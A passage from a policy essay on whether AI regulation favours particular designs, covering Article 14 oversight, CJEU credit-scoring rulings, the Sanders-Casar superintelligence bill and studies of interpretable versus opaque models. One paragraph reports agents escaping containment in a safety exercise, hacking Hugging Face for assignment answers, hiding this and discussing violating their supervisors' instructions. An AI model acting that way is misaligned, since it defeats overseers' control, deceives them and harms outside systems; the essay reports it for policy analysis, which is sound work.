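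### How official guidance reads the duties

In May 2026 the Commission was still promising separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements. Some national authorities have written their own. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), published a guide to Article 14 that came out of a pilot scheme with companies. The guide is not binding, and the agency intends to update it as European standards develop.

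AESIA leaves the deployer to choose how much autonomy a system gets and asks the provider to build the controls for that level. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends a human in the loop, even where the volume of actions is high. It describes a human on the loop as "not particularly recommended" because harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to reverse. But AESIA acknowledges in the same guide that there are often too many actions for a person to intervene in every one.

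Two invented examples illustrate the preference. In the first, a system proposes amounts of financial aid for families, and an official validates each one. In the second, an insulin pump proposes the next dose, and a doctor validates or adjusts it before the patient administers it. AESIA writes that this pump "must be designed" with a human in the loop. Pumps already on the market adjust insulin every few minutes without asking a doctor, so a manufacturer that followed the example literally would have to remove the feature that makes such a pump useful. Article 14 does not require this, but a cautious company may treat an official recommendation as a rule, which can turn a performance standard into a design standard.

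Other parts of the guide don't favour any particular design. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives wrong outputs in a test environment. The pump might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the hospital would record whether the doctor noticed. This test measures whether oversight works, and a hospital could run it on an interpretable or opaque model, whether staff approve each dose or only watch for alarms.

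AESIA wants people to be able to interpret a system's "reasoning mechanisms and results", whereas Article 14(4) mentions only the output. Taken literally, the Spanish wording would be a serious obstacle for neural networks, but AESIA proposes milder measures that are possible with an opaque model: counterfactuals and plain-language explanations adapted to the reader.

The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, took a similar position in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, published with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance describes six kinds of explanation. One gives the reasons behind an output. The others cover who is responsible, what data the organisation used, and what it did about fairness, about safety and performance, and about the system's impact on people. An organisation can give most of these without tracing a model's internal steps. The regulator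 accepts opaque models where an organisation has considered the risks beforehand and can add suitable interpretation tools. Every kind of model therefore remains lawful, but organisations that choose an opaque one have more to do, which is a cost penalty in the sense used here.

### What the Court of Justice requires companies to explain

Guidance can be ignored, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) is the final authority on what EU law means. Two of its credit-scoring judgments bear directly on whether the GDPR favours some designs over others.

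In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the bank generally could not give one because it lacked the information.

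The ruling weakens the incentive to add a nominal human. Before SCHUFA, a hospital seemed able to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a doctor confirm each ranking. Now a supplier whose rankings doctors almost always follow might have to meet the conditions of Article 22 anyway. The case involved three separate parties, so its implications are less clear for a hospital that runs its own software. Where the reasoning does apply, it narrows the gap between advisory and autonomous systems by raising the burden on advisory ones, rather than lowering the burden on autonomous ones as critics wanted.

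In the second case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's judgment, the agency told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed that her credit standing was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

An expert appointed by the court in Vienna listed the minimum the agency should disclose: the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to the customer for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The agency should also give the customer a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could verify the answer. These requirements describe a scorecard, whereas a neural network has no fixed value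 for each factor because the effect of one depends on the others. If the Court had adopted the list, the right to an explanation would have come close to excluding opaque models from credit scoring.

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the Court instead requires the company to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It might be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that the Court also rejected a detailed step-by-step description as not concise and intelligible enough. A company with a simple scorecard therefore has to write an explanation that a customer can follow, as a company with a neural network does, and cannot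 comply by publishing the formula alone.

A complex model can probably meet this test with a counterfactual explanation. If a network refuses an applicant who has missed two bills, the company can run it again with one missed bill and report whether the result changes. This explanation is true of the model that made the decision. Other methods carry more legal risk, such as fitting a simple model to imitate the network's output. If the imitation is poor, the company will be describing principles it did not apply. A rerun shows only the effect of one change, though, and may not explain how the company used the rest of the applicant's data. The Court suggested counterfactual information as an example and did not rule that it would always suffice.

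The law gives trade secrets limited protection. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. So a developer can keep a valuable model from customers and competitors, but must be ready to explain it to the authority or court.

### Article 14(4) applied to three systems

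The rulings deal with readability in data protection law. One can test whether the AI Act is as neutral about autonomy by applying the five abilities that Article 14(4) requires for the overseer to three products in high-risk uses: a triage score that a clinician reviews, an opaque classifier that labels skin lesions, and an agent that manages a hospital's patient queue and takes thousands of actions an hour.

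| The overseer must be able to | Reviewed triage score | Opaque image classifier | High-speed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and notice anomalies | Read the scoring rules and error rates | Read error rates for each patient group and track results | Rely on automatic alerts |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training and forced errors | Training and forced errors | The same, for people who review alerts |
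| Interpret the output | Follow the sum | Use tested probabilities | Read summaries of what the agent did and why |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Enter another priority | Order a biopsy | Undo a booking, but not a message already sent |
| Intervene or stop safely | Rank patients by hand | Return to unaided diagnosis | Halt without leaving linked tasks half finished |

The triage score passes easily, as critics would predict. Its main problem is automation bias, because a clinician who sees the score may stop looking at the patient.

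The classifier can meet the law's requirements more easily than the critics' argument implies. Paragraph 4 requires the overseer to interpret the output, and a doctor can interpret an output of 0.8 if about 80 of every 100 lesions with that output have turned out to be malignant. Nobody has to know which features of the image produced the number. The provider must have tested the figure on patients like those in the clinic, but a careful manufacturer would do that anyway. The text therefore leaves the choice of model open for a classifier that advises a doctor.

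The agent is much harder to oversee. Suppose it takes 3,600 actions an hour and a nurse needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking an hour of its work would take 30 hours, so the hospital would need 30 nurses for one agent. If the provider can identify in advance the 1% of actions that could do serious harm, and the agent waits for approval of those, one nurse could do the checking in 18 minutes of each hour. The law would allow both arrangements, and the difference in cost comes from how well the provider can separate dangerous actions from routine ones. The regulators' argument is most persuasive here, but it fails if the harm comes from combinations of actions that look harmless one at a time, because no single action would trigger a check.

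The wording also leaves the agent's provider some freedom. The overseer must have the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the fourth is a list of alternatives: not using the system, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output. A provider could argue that a hospital satisfies the fourth by not using the agent for messages that nobody can recall once they are sent. It is unknown whether an authority would accept this argument.

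Providers of general-purpose agents also have to work out whether these duties apply to them. Under the draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. Hogan Lovells calls this a "very significant expansion" that could bring chatbots and agentic systems under the high-risk requirements. A provider can respond by restricting the uses it sells the agent for, which leaves the design unchanged but shrinks its market.

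### Where the text prescribes a human step

Remote biometric identification is the clearest exception to the law's neutrality, because the law limits the system's autonomy. The provider may use any kind of model, however hard it is to interpret, but two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement would apply even if the system made fewer mistakes than any pair of human checkers.

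For other high-risk systems, the Act does not state how little supervision would be acceptable, or what evidence could justify that level. Griesel and Matschak, writing in April 2024 about the draft Act, object that it "remains unclear" how to meet such intensive requirements in a product built to save money by deciding autonomously. If the hospital buys the deciding tool so that nobody has to rank patients, requiring someone to supervise the ranking removes part of the benefit.

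Testing can reduce the amount of human oversight a provider must offer under Article 14 but cannot replace it, because the article contains no exemption for well-tested systems. The Commission's expert group on AI suggested in its 2019 ethics guidelines that intensive testing could make up for weak oversight, and AESIA likewise writes that less oversight calls for more demanding verification and governance. A provider of a tool that makes decisions could use that principle to argue for large trials, strict operating limits and regular audits in place of a person at every decision. Griesel and Matschak add that providers have little leeway in any case, because the systems concerned are high-risk by definition.

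The political documents behind the Act were also less neutral than its text. In 2021, the year it proposed the Act, the Commission wrote that AI should never be a stand-alone decision-maker in law enforcement, migration and asylum, and that in medicine a physician should make the final decision on treatment. The legislators put no such general rule into Article 14, and they even allowed national law to lift the two-person check in law enforcement, migration and asylum. An official interpreting "commensurate" may still have the earlier policy in mind, and a manufacturer planning a product years ahead has to guess how officials will read the word.

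The argument that the law is neutral about design is therefore strong for opaque models, because courts and legislators have left developers several ways to explain or interpret them. It is weak for systems that act autonomously. The law's wording is flexible, but developers of these systems have little official assurance about how authorities will apply it.

### Whether rules can direct innovation usefully

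Some defenders of regulation go further and argue that pressure on design can help innovation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, made this case in a 2021 report on UK policy, "Regulate to Innovate". On this view, clear rules give developers certainty and customers a reason to trust what they buy.

The economic version of this argument is the Porter hypothesis. In 1991, and at greater length with Claas van der Linde in 1995, the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that offset some or all of the cost of complying. Porter and van der Linde reasoned that companies overlook profitable improvements because managers have limited time and information, and that a rule directs their attention to waste. For example, Dutch flower growers under pressure over pesticides and fertiliser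 in the soil moved to closed systems in water and rock wool, which cut pollution and made flower quality more consistent. Porter and van der Linde argued that rules should set outcomes and leave the technology to companies, so their argument supports the AI Act only to the extent that the Act does this.

The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney immediately challenged the argument in 1995. They replied that one can find success stories for almost any policy, and that the savings companies reported were tiny compared with what they spent on pollution control. In 1997 Palmer and Adam Jaffe found that American manufacturing industries spent more on research after their compliance spending rose, but did not clearly produce more patents. Later studies have given more support to the claim that environmental rules stimulate some innovation than to the claim that they leave companies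 better off overall.

At least one case in AI fits the modest claim. Wachter and two colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 with the GDPR explicitly in mind, and in 2025 the Court of Justice suggested providing very similar information as a way to comply. The prospect of a legal duty helped to produce a technique that makes the duty easier to meet with opaque models. The technique did not make those models more accurate, so the case is evidence that compliance became easier, not that AI improved.

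Defenders who use the Porter argument also concede a point to the critics. If rules direct research towards explanation and supervision, they influence which designs improve fastest, so they do not leave design entirely to the builder. Defenders then have to show that the favoured direction is a good one.

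## The case for restricting some designs on purpose

Some supporters of regulation agree with the critics that rules on oversight and explanation influence which AI systems get built, and they want lawmakers to use that influence. They argue that institutions owe people reasons they can contest, that autonomy itself adds risk, and that an unregulated market would also favour particular designs.

### Reasons that people can contest

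The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the fullest defence of a duty to explain in *The Right to Explanation* (2021). She bases the right to an explanation on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to present one's case to decision-makers and to plan around their rules. Such an interest justifies a right if it is important and widely shared, if something regularly threatens it, and if the right protects it without imposing too great a burden. Vredenburgh thinks the interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, and that opacity seriously threatens it.

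Suppose a benefits office cuts a disabled woman's home care from 40 hours a week to 25. She needs to know which facts count so she can prepare for the next assessment, and whether the office relied on a wrong fact or an unfair rule so she can challenge this one. Vredenburgh argues for both a causal explanation, of which rule and which facts led to 25 hours, and a normative explanation, of what justifies the rule. A counterfactual explanation, such as "two recorded falls would have kept you at 40 hours", gives part of the causal explanation and none of the normative one. An office that uses an opaque model can't justify the rule to her because it can't state the rule, even if it can defend its decision to buy the model.

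Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* reaches a similar view from democratic theory. It argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. On this view, the objection would remain even if opaque systems produced better results.

Opponents reply that accuracy also matters to the people affected. If a readable model misses cancers that an opaque one would find, choosing the readable model harms some patients. This is the core of London's reliability argument. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that readable models usually predict worse. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that anyone can extract the necessary explanations from automated systems, and would judge those systems by their outcomes instead. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025),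 in *No right to an explanation*, consider a general right to an explanation often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

Judging outcomes would catch some failures that individual explanations miss. An audit might show that the benefits office gives stroke patients too little care, which no single patient could discover. But the woman would not learn from the audit why she got 25 hours, and her assessment could be wrong even if the system treated stroke patients fairly on average. Vredenburgh's own condition also limits the right, because a large enough loss of accuracy would make it intolerably burdensome. So someone must measure that loss before the philosophical argument can settle how far to restrict opaque models.

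### When accurate advice makes decisions worse

A second defence of explanation accepts that only outcomes matter. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, points out that high-risk systems usually advise a person, so the accuracy of the final decision is what counts. A more accurate system does not guarantee a better decision.

Buijsman cites a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants first decided alone, then saw the answer of an AI that was right 86% of the time, and could change their own answer. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% in a control group without AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

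People can also rely on a system too much. In a 2022 study, Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate spent less time, made fewer clicks and did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate.

This evidence can also be used to argue against human oversight. Participants in the hotel experiment would have been right 86% of the time if they had accepted every answer from the AI, so a critic could conclude that the AI should decide alone. The results support restricting opaque advice only where there is another reason to keep a person involved.

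They also do not show that opacity caused the errors. In a more relevant 2024 study by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who saw bare answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its accuracy fell. But Buijsman reports that in other experiments the usual post hoc explanations, including counterfactuals, have brought little or no improvement in joint decisions, although explanations designed to make a particular answer easier to check have helped. Buijsman thinks the usual methods fail to make the systems understandable, so these experiments provide little evidence about the value of real understanding. That may be right, but then a law requiring today's explanations could impose a burden and bring little benefit.

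Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these difficulties, the argument from outcomes does not count against it. He also thinks a strict duty to explain would keep AI out of high-risk uses altogether, because nobody can yet explain complex models properly. He therefore proposes restricting the role of opaque models rather than banning them, so that they do not produce an output that a person merely accepts or rejects as the final decision.

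He gives several examples of permissible roles for AI. One system suggests tests for a patient who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from the results. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, an AI replaced one of the usual two radiologists, and either the AI or the remaining radiologist could send a patient for further tests. A health insurer lets software automatically pay claims with high scores and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI advice, so every claimant who is refused can get reasons from the person who made the decision.

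The insurer gives its model a lot of autonomy to approve claims but bars it from refusing them, which leaves much of the design space open. This arrangement would be harder to use in hospital triage because, while paying one claim does not normally delay another, moving one patient up a queue moves others down, and those patients may want reasons too.

### Autonomy as a source of risk

The argument about reasons mainly concerns opaque systems. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face address autonomy instead. They argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and they distinguish five levels of autonomy by how much of a program's operation the AI model determines. The hospital examples here are illustrations.

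| Level | What the model determines | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises a nurse's notes |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends a record to the heart or general list |
| Tool caller | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Chooses and orders a blood test |
| Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues and what it does next | Orders a test, reads the result and rebooks the patient |
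| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own program to reorganise the queue |

Errors matter more at the higher levels because they may have effects before anyone sees them. A nurse misled by a false sentence in a summary might still notice the error, but a multi-step agent can base its next five actions on that sentence. Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. They see value in agents at the lower levels and oppose only the top level, where a system can write and run code beyond limits that its developers set in advance.

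An obvious objection is that the scale measures control over a program, not the harm the program can do. A router that opens one of two dam gates could flood a town, while an agent that writes its own code on an isolated computer might do no damage. This objection implies that lawmakers should restrict what a system can access, not its autonomy.

An incident in 2026 weakened that reply. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. If agents can break limits on access, those limits are a weaker substitute for limits on autonomy. But one incident does not establish how often agents break such limits,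 and better containment might have prevented this one.

The definition of the top level is also hard to use in a law. Coding agents now routinely write and run programs, so a broad reading would ban products in daily use. Under a narrow reading, developers could avoid the ban by setting almost any limit in advance.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative called "Scientist AI". It would be non-agentic, with no goals of its own and no ability to act in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, and would remain uncertain where several theories fit. For example, if asked what would happen if a hospital delayed a patient by an hour, it might estimate a 4% risk of serious harm, but it would take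 no further action.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using such a system as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and separate software would block the action if that probability exceeded a set threshold. A hospital could check every action of a fast agent this way without employing 30 nurses. Because the guardrail is designed to work with agents, it supports requiring a particular kind of supervision more directly than banning agents.

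The main objection to non-agentic AI as a legal category is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent. A short program can query the predictor for the action most likely to shorten a queue, carry out that action, and repeat. A restriction would therefore have to cover the model, the surrounding software, and the people who deploy it. Companies would also have a strong incentive to add that program, since many customers would pay more for finished work than for advice.

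### How competition can favour a design

The third argument rests on that incentive. If competition pushes all companies towards autonomous and opaque systems, the range of designs will narrow even without regulation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the research nonprofit AI Futures Project, told senators that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to automate AI research itself (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said people would then resemble the board of a company composed entirely of AIs and would depend on AI-generated explanations to understand what was happening.

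Kokotajlo was warning about a loss of control, but Arthur's model connects that to lock-in, because companies in such a race gain experience mainly with autonomous systems. Staff who no longer do the work themselves may also lose the skill to supervise it.

The earlier example with two hospital tools shows how this might happen without any regulation. The values are still 100 for the advising tool, 110 for the deciding tool and 2 for each adoption, but the deciding tool now also does 15 worth of harm to patients, which the hospital does not pay for. The first hospital chooses the deciding tool, by 110 to 100, although the advising tool would be better once the harm is included, by 100 to 95.

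After three adoptions, lawmakers make hospitals pay for the harm. The deciding tool is now worth 110 + 6 − 15 = 101 to the next hospital and the advising tool is still worth 100, so hospitals keep choosing the deciding tool. If the first three hospitals had chosen the advising tool, it would now be worth 106. The market has locked in the worse design, just as the law did in the critics' version.

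Liebowitz and Margolis rely on early discounts to prevent harmful lock-in, but such discounts are less likely here because much of the advising tool's advantage goes to patients, whom its owner cannot charge. The example also suggests that liability could solve the problem without restricting any design. If hospitals had been liable for the harm from the start, the first hospital would have chosen the advising tool. Supporters of restriction therefore need to explain why liability would not be enough. They have a good answer where nobody can trace the harm to a system, or where the damages would be more than any company could pay.

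### A bill that names traits

The most far-reaching attempt to put such a restriction into law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban building or deploying either kind.

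The bill would also ban less capable systems that display a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a single one is enough to make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system, even inside a company. From the accounts in Reason and in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the listed traits include the capacity to:

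- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- circumvent restrictions to hack into computers;
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

These traits concern what a system can do, so the bill would exclude systems by their performance. None of them requires an interpretable model, and a developer may use any architecture that lacks the listed abilities. The effect on autonomous designs could still be severe, since an agent that improves its own code might be unlawful even if it had never caused any harm.

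The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell such systems. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

Critics say the list would catch AI that people already use. Reason notes that the sponsors, in announcing the bill, said current models could "automate research to build smarter AI" and get around restrictions to hack into computers. On that description, today's leading models already have two of the listed traits. Reason also objects that criminal penalties would extend to reckless violations, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) without defining it. The trait of deceiving humans looks broad as well, since read literally it could cover a program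 that bluffs at poker.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and mentioned possible "medical breakthroughs". Some people inside the industry want the ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking in a personal capacity, who considers "an existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the present course. Cappelletti also reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

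Some opponents of the bill accept part of its sponsors' case. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supported an AI agency and possibly a pause of several years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country. He was responding to the bill's announcement on 3 September, before the full text appeared. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which would restrict far fewer systems if lawmakers could define the term.

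### What supporters of restriction have to show

Supporters of restriction must first show that the designs they would restrict are worse on balance, after counting the benefits people would lose. For credit or benefits decisions, researchers can compare error rates, successful appeals and the time staff spend on explanations. They cannot make such a comparison for human extinction. Someone who shares Scholz's estimate will think almost no gain in performance is worth the risk, while someone who considers catastrophe very unlikely will give weight to the medicines that restrictions would delay. Evidence about today's agents can narrow that disagreement but cannot establish what much more capable systems would do.

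They must also define the restricted designs clearly enough for a developer to know in advance what is legal. American proposals differ on this. According to Congress Docket, a Senate bill from 2025 defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders-Casar threshold. Sherman (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, tried to include traits such as self-preservation and avoiding shutdown. A computing threshold is easier to check, because a regulator can examine records of chips and training, but it is a poor measure of danger, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. Traits describe the danger more directly, but a regulator must test for them, and a system that can deceive people might conceal them.

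International enforcement matters more for some of these arguments than for others. A German bank's duty to give reasons protects its applicants whatever banks elsewhere do. A ban meant to prevent a global catastrophe can fail if one capable country stays outside it, and companies abroad would keep improving the banned design. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements, and the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also mentions export controls.

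Such an agreement would need China to take part, and President Donald Trump did not want one. In September 2026, the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described superintelligence as a race that the United States was winning, Roll Call reported. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

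## Does an interpretable model predict worse?

Both sides of the dispute need to know how much accuracy a developer gives up by choosing a model that people can follow. The critics assume that the best systems are often opaque, while Vredenburgh's right to an explanation no longer applies if respecting it is too burdensome. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim was about structured data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age or a borrower's missed payments. On such data, Rudin wrote, neural networks and other complex models often do no better than much simpler ones.

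Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret its models, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Its predictions improved significantly after it reprocessed the data.

Another example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes are just as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of those inputs, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). But a company could hardly charge courts for three rules that anyone can copy, so an opaque product can succeed without predicting better. The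 popularity of opaque models is therefore weak evidence that they are more accurate.

### Why noise favours simple models

Rudin's general argument relies on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect: many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call the group of near-best models the Rashomon set,

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε },

where L(f) is the error of model f, f\* is the best model available and ε is the extra error one is willing to accept. According to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), a large Rashomon set guarantees, under suitable assumptions, that a simpler model of similar accuracy exists. The intuition is geometric. If every curve in a wide band around a wiggly line fits the data well, the band probably also contains a smoother line.

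*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why large Rashomon sets are common. Suppose two patients have the same age, pulse and blood pressure, but one deteriorates and the other recovers. No model can predict both outcomes correctly from those data. A complex model tends to fit such chance differences as if they were patterns, so it does worse on new patients. Analysts therefore limit themselves to simpler models, a larger share of which perform nearly as well as the best one. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) proves, for one kind of linear model, that adding noise to the inputs enlarges this share.

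A developer can roughly check whether an interpretable model would predict worse on a given problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms on the data. If they perform about equally well, a simple model may match them. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) advises developers to start with a simple model and measure how much each increase in complexity improves performance. A hospital could ask for those measurements before accepting a manufacturer's claim that only an opaque model would work.

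The theory doesn't specify how large a loss is acceptable, so someone has to choose ε. An error rate one percentage point above the best model's matters little for sorting spam but may matter for detecting sepsis.

### An additive model, read by hand

Breiman himself believed that accurate models had to be complex. Rudin suspects that he was comparing complex models only with linear ones and with early decision trees, which are cruder than today's interpretable models. A linear model that includes age must raise or lower the risk by the same amount for every extra year. A generalised additive model can let the risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, write it as

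f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_k(x_k).

Each g is a curve that shows how one input affects the prediction, whatever the values of the other inputs.

Suppose a triage model uses three such curves to predict whether a patient will need intensive care, starting from a base score of −3.0. The patient is 71, with a pulse of 118 and a systolic blood pressure of 95. A nurse reads 0.9 off the pulse curve, 1.1 off the blood pressure curve and 0.6 off the age curve. The total is −3.0 + 0.9 + 1.1 + 0.6 = −0.4. The standard formula for turning the score into a probability gives 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or about 40%. The nurse can see that blood pressure contributed most. If a normal pulse adds nothing to the score, the nurse can work out that the predicted risk would have been about 21% with a normal pulse.

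Additive models can include a few terms for pairs of inputs. If a fast pulse is more dangerous when blood pressure is low, a joint term might add another 0.4, which would raise this patient's risk to 50%. Additive models can therefore handle the kind of interaction that critics cite in favour of neural networks. But ten inputs form 45 possible pairs and thirty form 435, so a model with every pair would be hard to follow. Pair terms also can't capture effects that depend on many inputs at once. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose performance on datasets dominated by such effects.

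Additive models may also be less clear than they look. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that equally accurate additive models can show quite different patterns, and *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) urges caution in calling them interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses. If two blood pressure readings rise and fall together, one model may attribute the risk to the first reading and another to the second, so a patient could get different reasons from two equally accurate models. Each set of reasons would still be true of the model that produced it.

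### Comparisons on ordinary tables

Most high-risk decisions about credit, jobs and benefits use tabular data, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 such datasets. They used 68,500 runs to search for each model's best settings, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This refutes the belief that only opaque models can be highly accurate, though opaque models could still be somewhat better on average.

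Doohan, Kook and Burke reviewed 143 papers that tested additive models and neural networks on the same data, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better. Neural networks tended to predict better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, although their advantage shrank over time. The review is limited here because most of the networks were of a basic type, which is often not the best opaque model for tabular data, and because the search for papers ended in November 2024, before the newest systems existed.

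*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, with more than 700,000 training runs. For predicting a quantity, additive models built from boosted trees and methods that search for a formula usually did best. For predicting a yes or no, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's properties did not predict which one would be. Developers of a triage or credit model would therefore have to try several. Methods that look for the smallest adequate model also took significantly longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". The extra time probably matters little to a company that trains a model once and uses it for years. Rudin reports that current methods find accurate small decision trees within seconds or minutes, even on large datasets.

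Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured the gap directly in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. On eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, four kinds of opaque model reached an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear model.

AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. Here, it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who turns out to be urgent than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. AUC alone does not determine how many decisions will be wrong, because that also depends on where the hospital sets its threshold. The last column below shows one possible case, assuming that the scores of urgent and non-urgent patients follow bell curves of equal width and that the hospital accepts false alarms for 10% of the non-urgent patients.

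| Model | AUC | Pairs ranked correctly, per 1,000 | Urgent patients found, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque (average of four) | 0.917 | 917 | 75 |
| Additive | 0.900 | 900 | 70 |
| Linear | 0.883 | 883 | 66 |

In an emergency department with 50,000 patients a year, a tenth of them urgent, even a difference of 0.017 would mean that the additive model missed nearly 250 more urgent patients than the opaque one. Nurses would catch some of them, and might catch more with a model they could follow. A hospital could still reasonably reject the additive model because of that loss, while a lender might accept a similar loss if readable reasons led to fewer disputes.

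The figure is only a rough guide. The eight datasets had between 270 and about 5,400 rows, and only three were medical; the others included data on spam emails and wine quality. The average performance of the four opaque models understates what the best one could do on each dataset. The additive model was also not the best of its kind, because it had no terms for pairs of inputs.

### Foundation models for tables

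The best opaque models have improved since most of these comparisons. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developer trains once on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. A hospital, for example, can give it the records and outcomes of past patients along with a new patient's record, and the network predicts the new patient's outcome without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

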